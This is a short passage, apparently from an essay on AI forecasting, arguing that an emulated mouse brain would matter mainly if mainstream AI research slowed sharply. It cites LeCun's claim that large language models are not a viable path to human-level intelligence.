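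That is more than a decade later than the Metaculus dates but about the same as the institute's. An emulated mouse could therefore make a difference mainly if ordinary AI research slows down a great deal. Some people expect it to run into trouble. LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Even if he is right, the emulation would have to compete with every other new idea that AI researchers tried in the meantime, most of which would be much cheaper to test than an emulated mouse.
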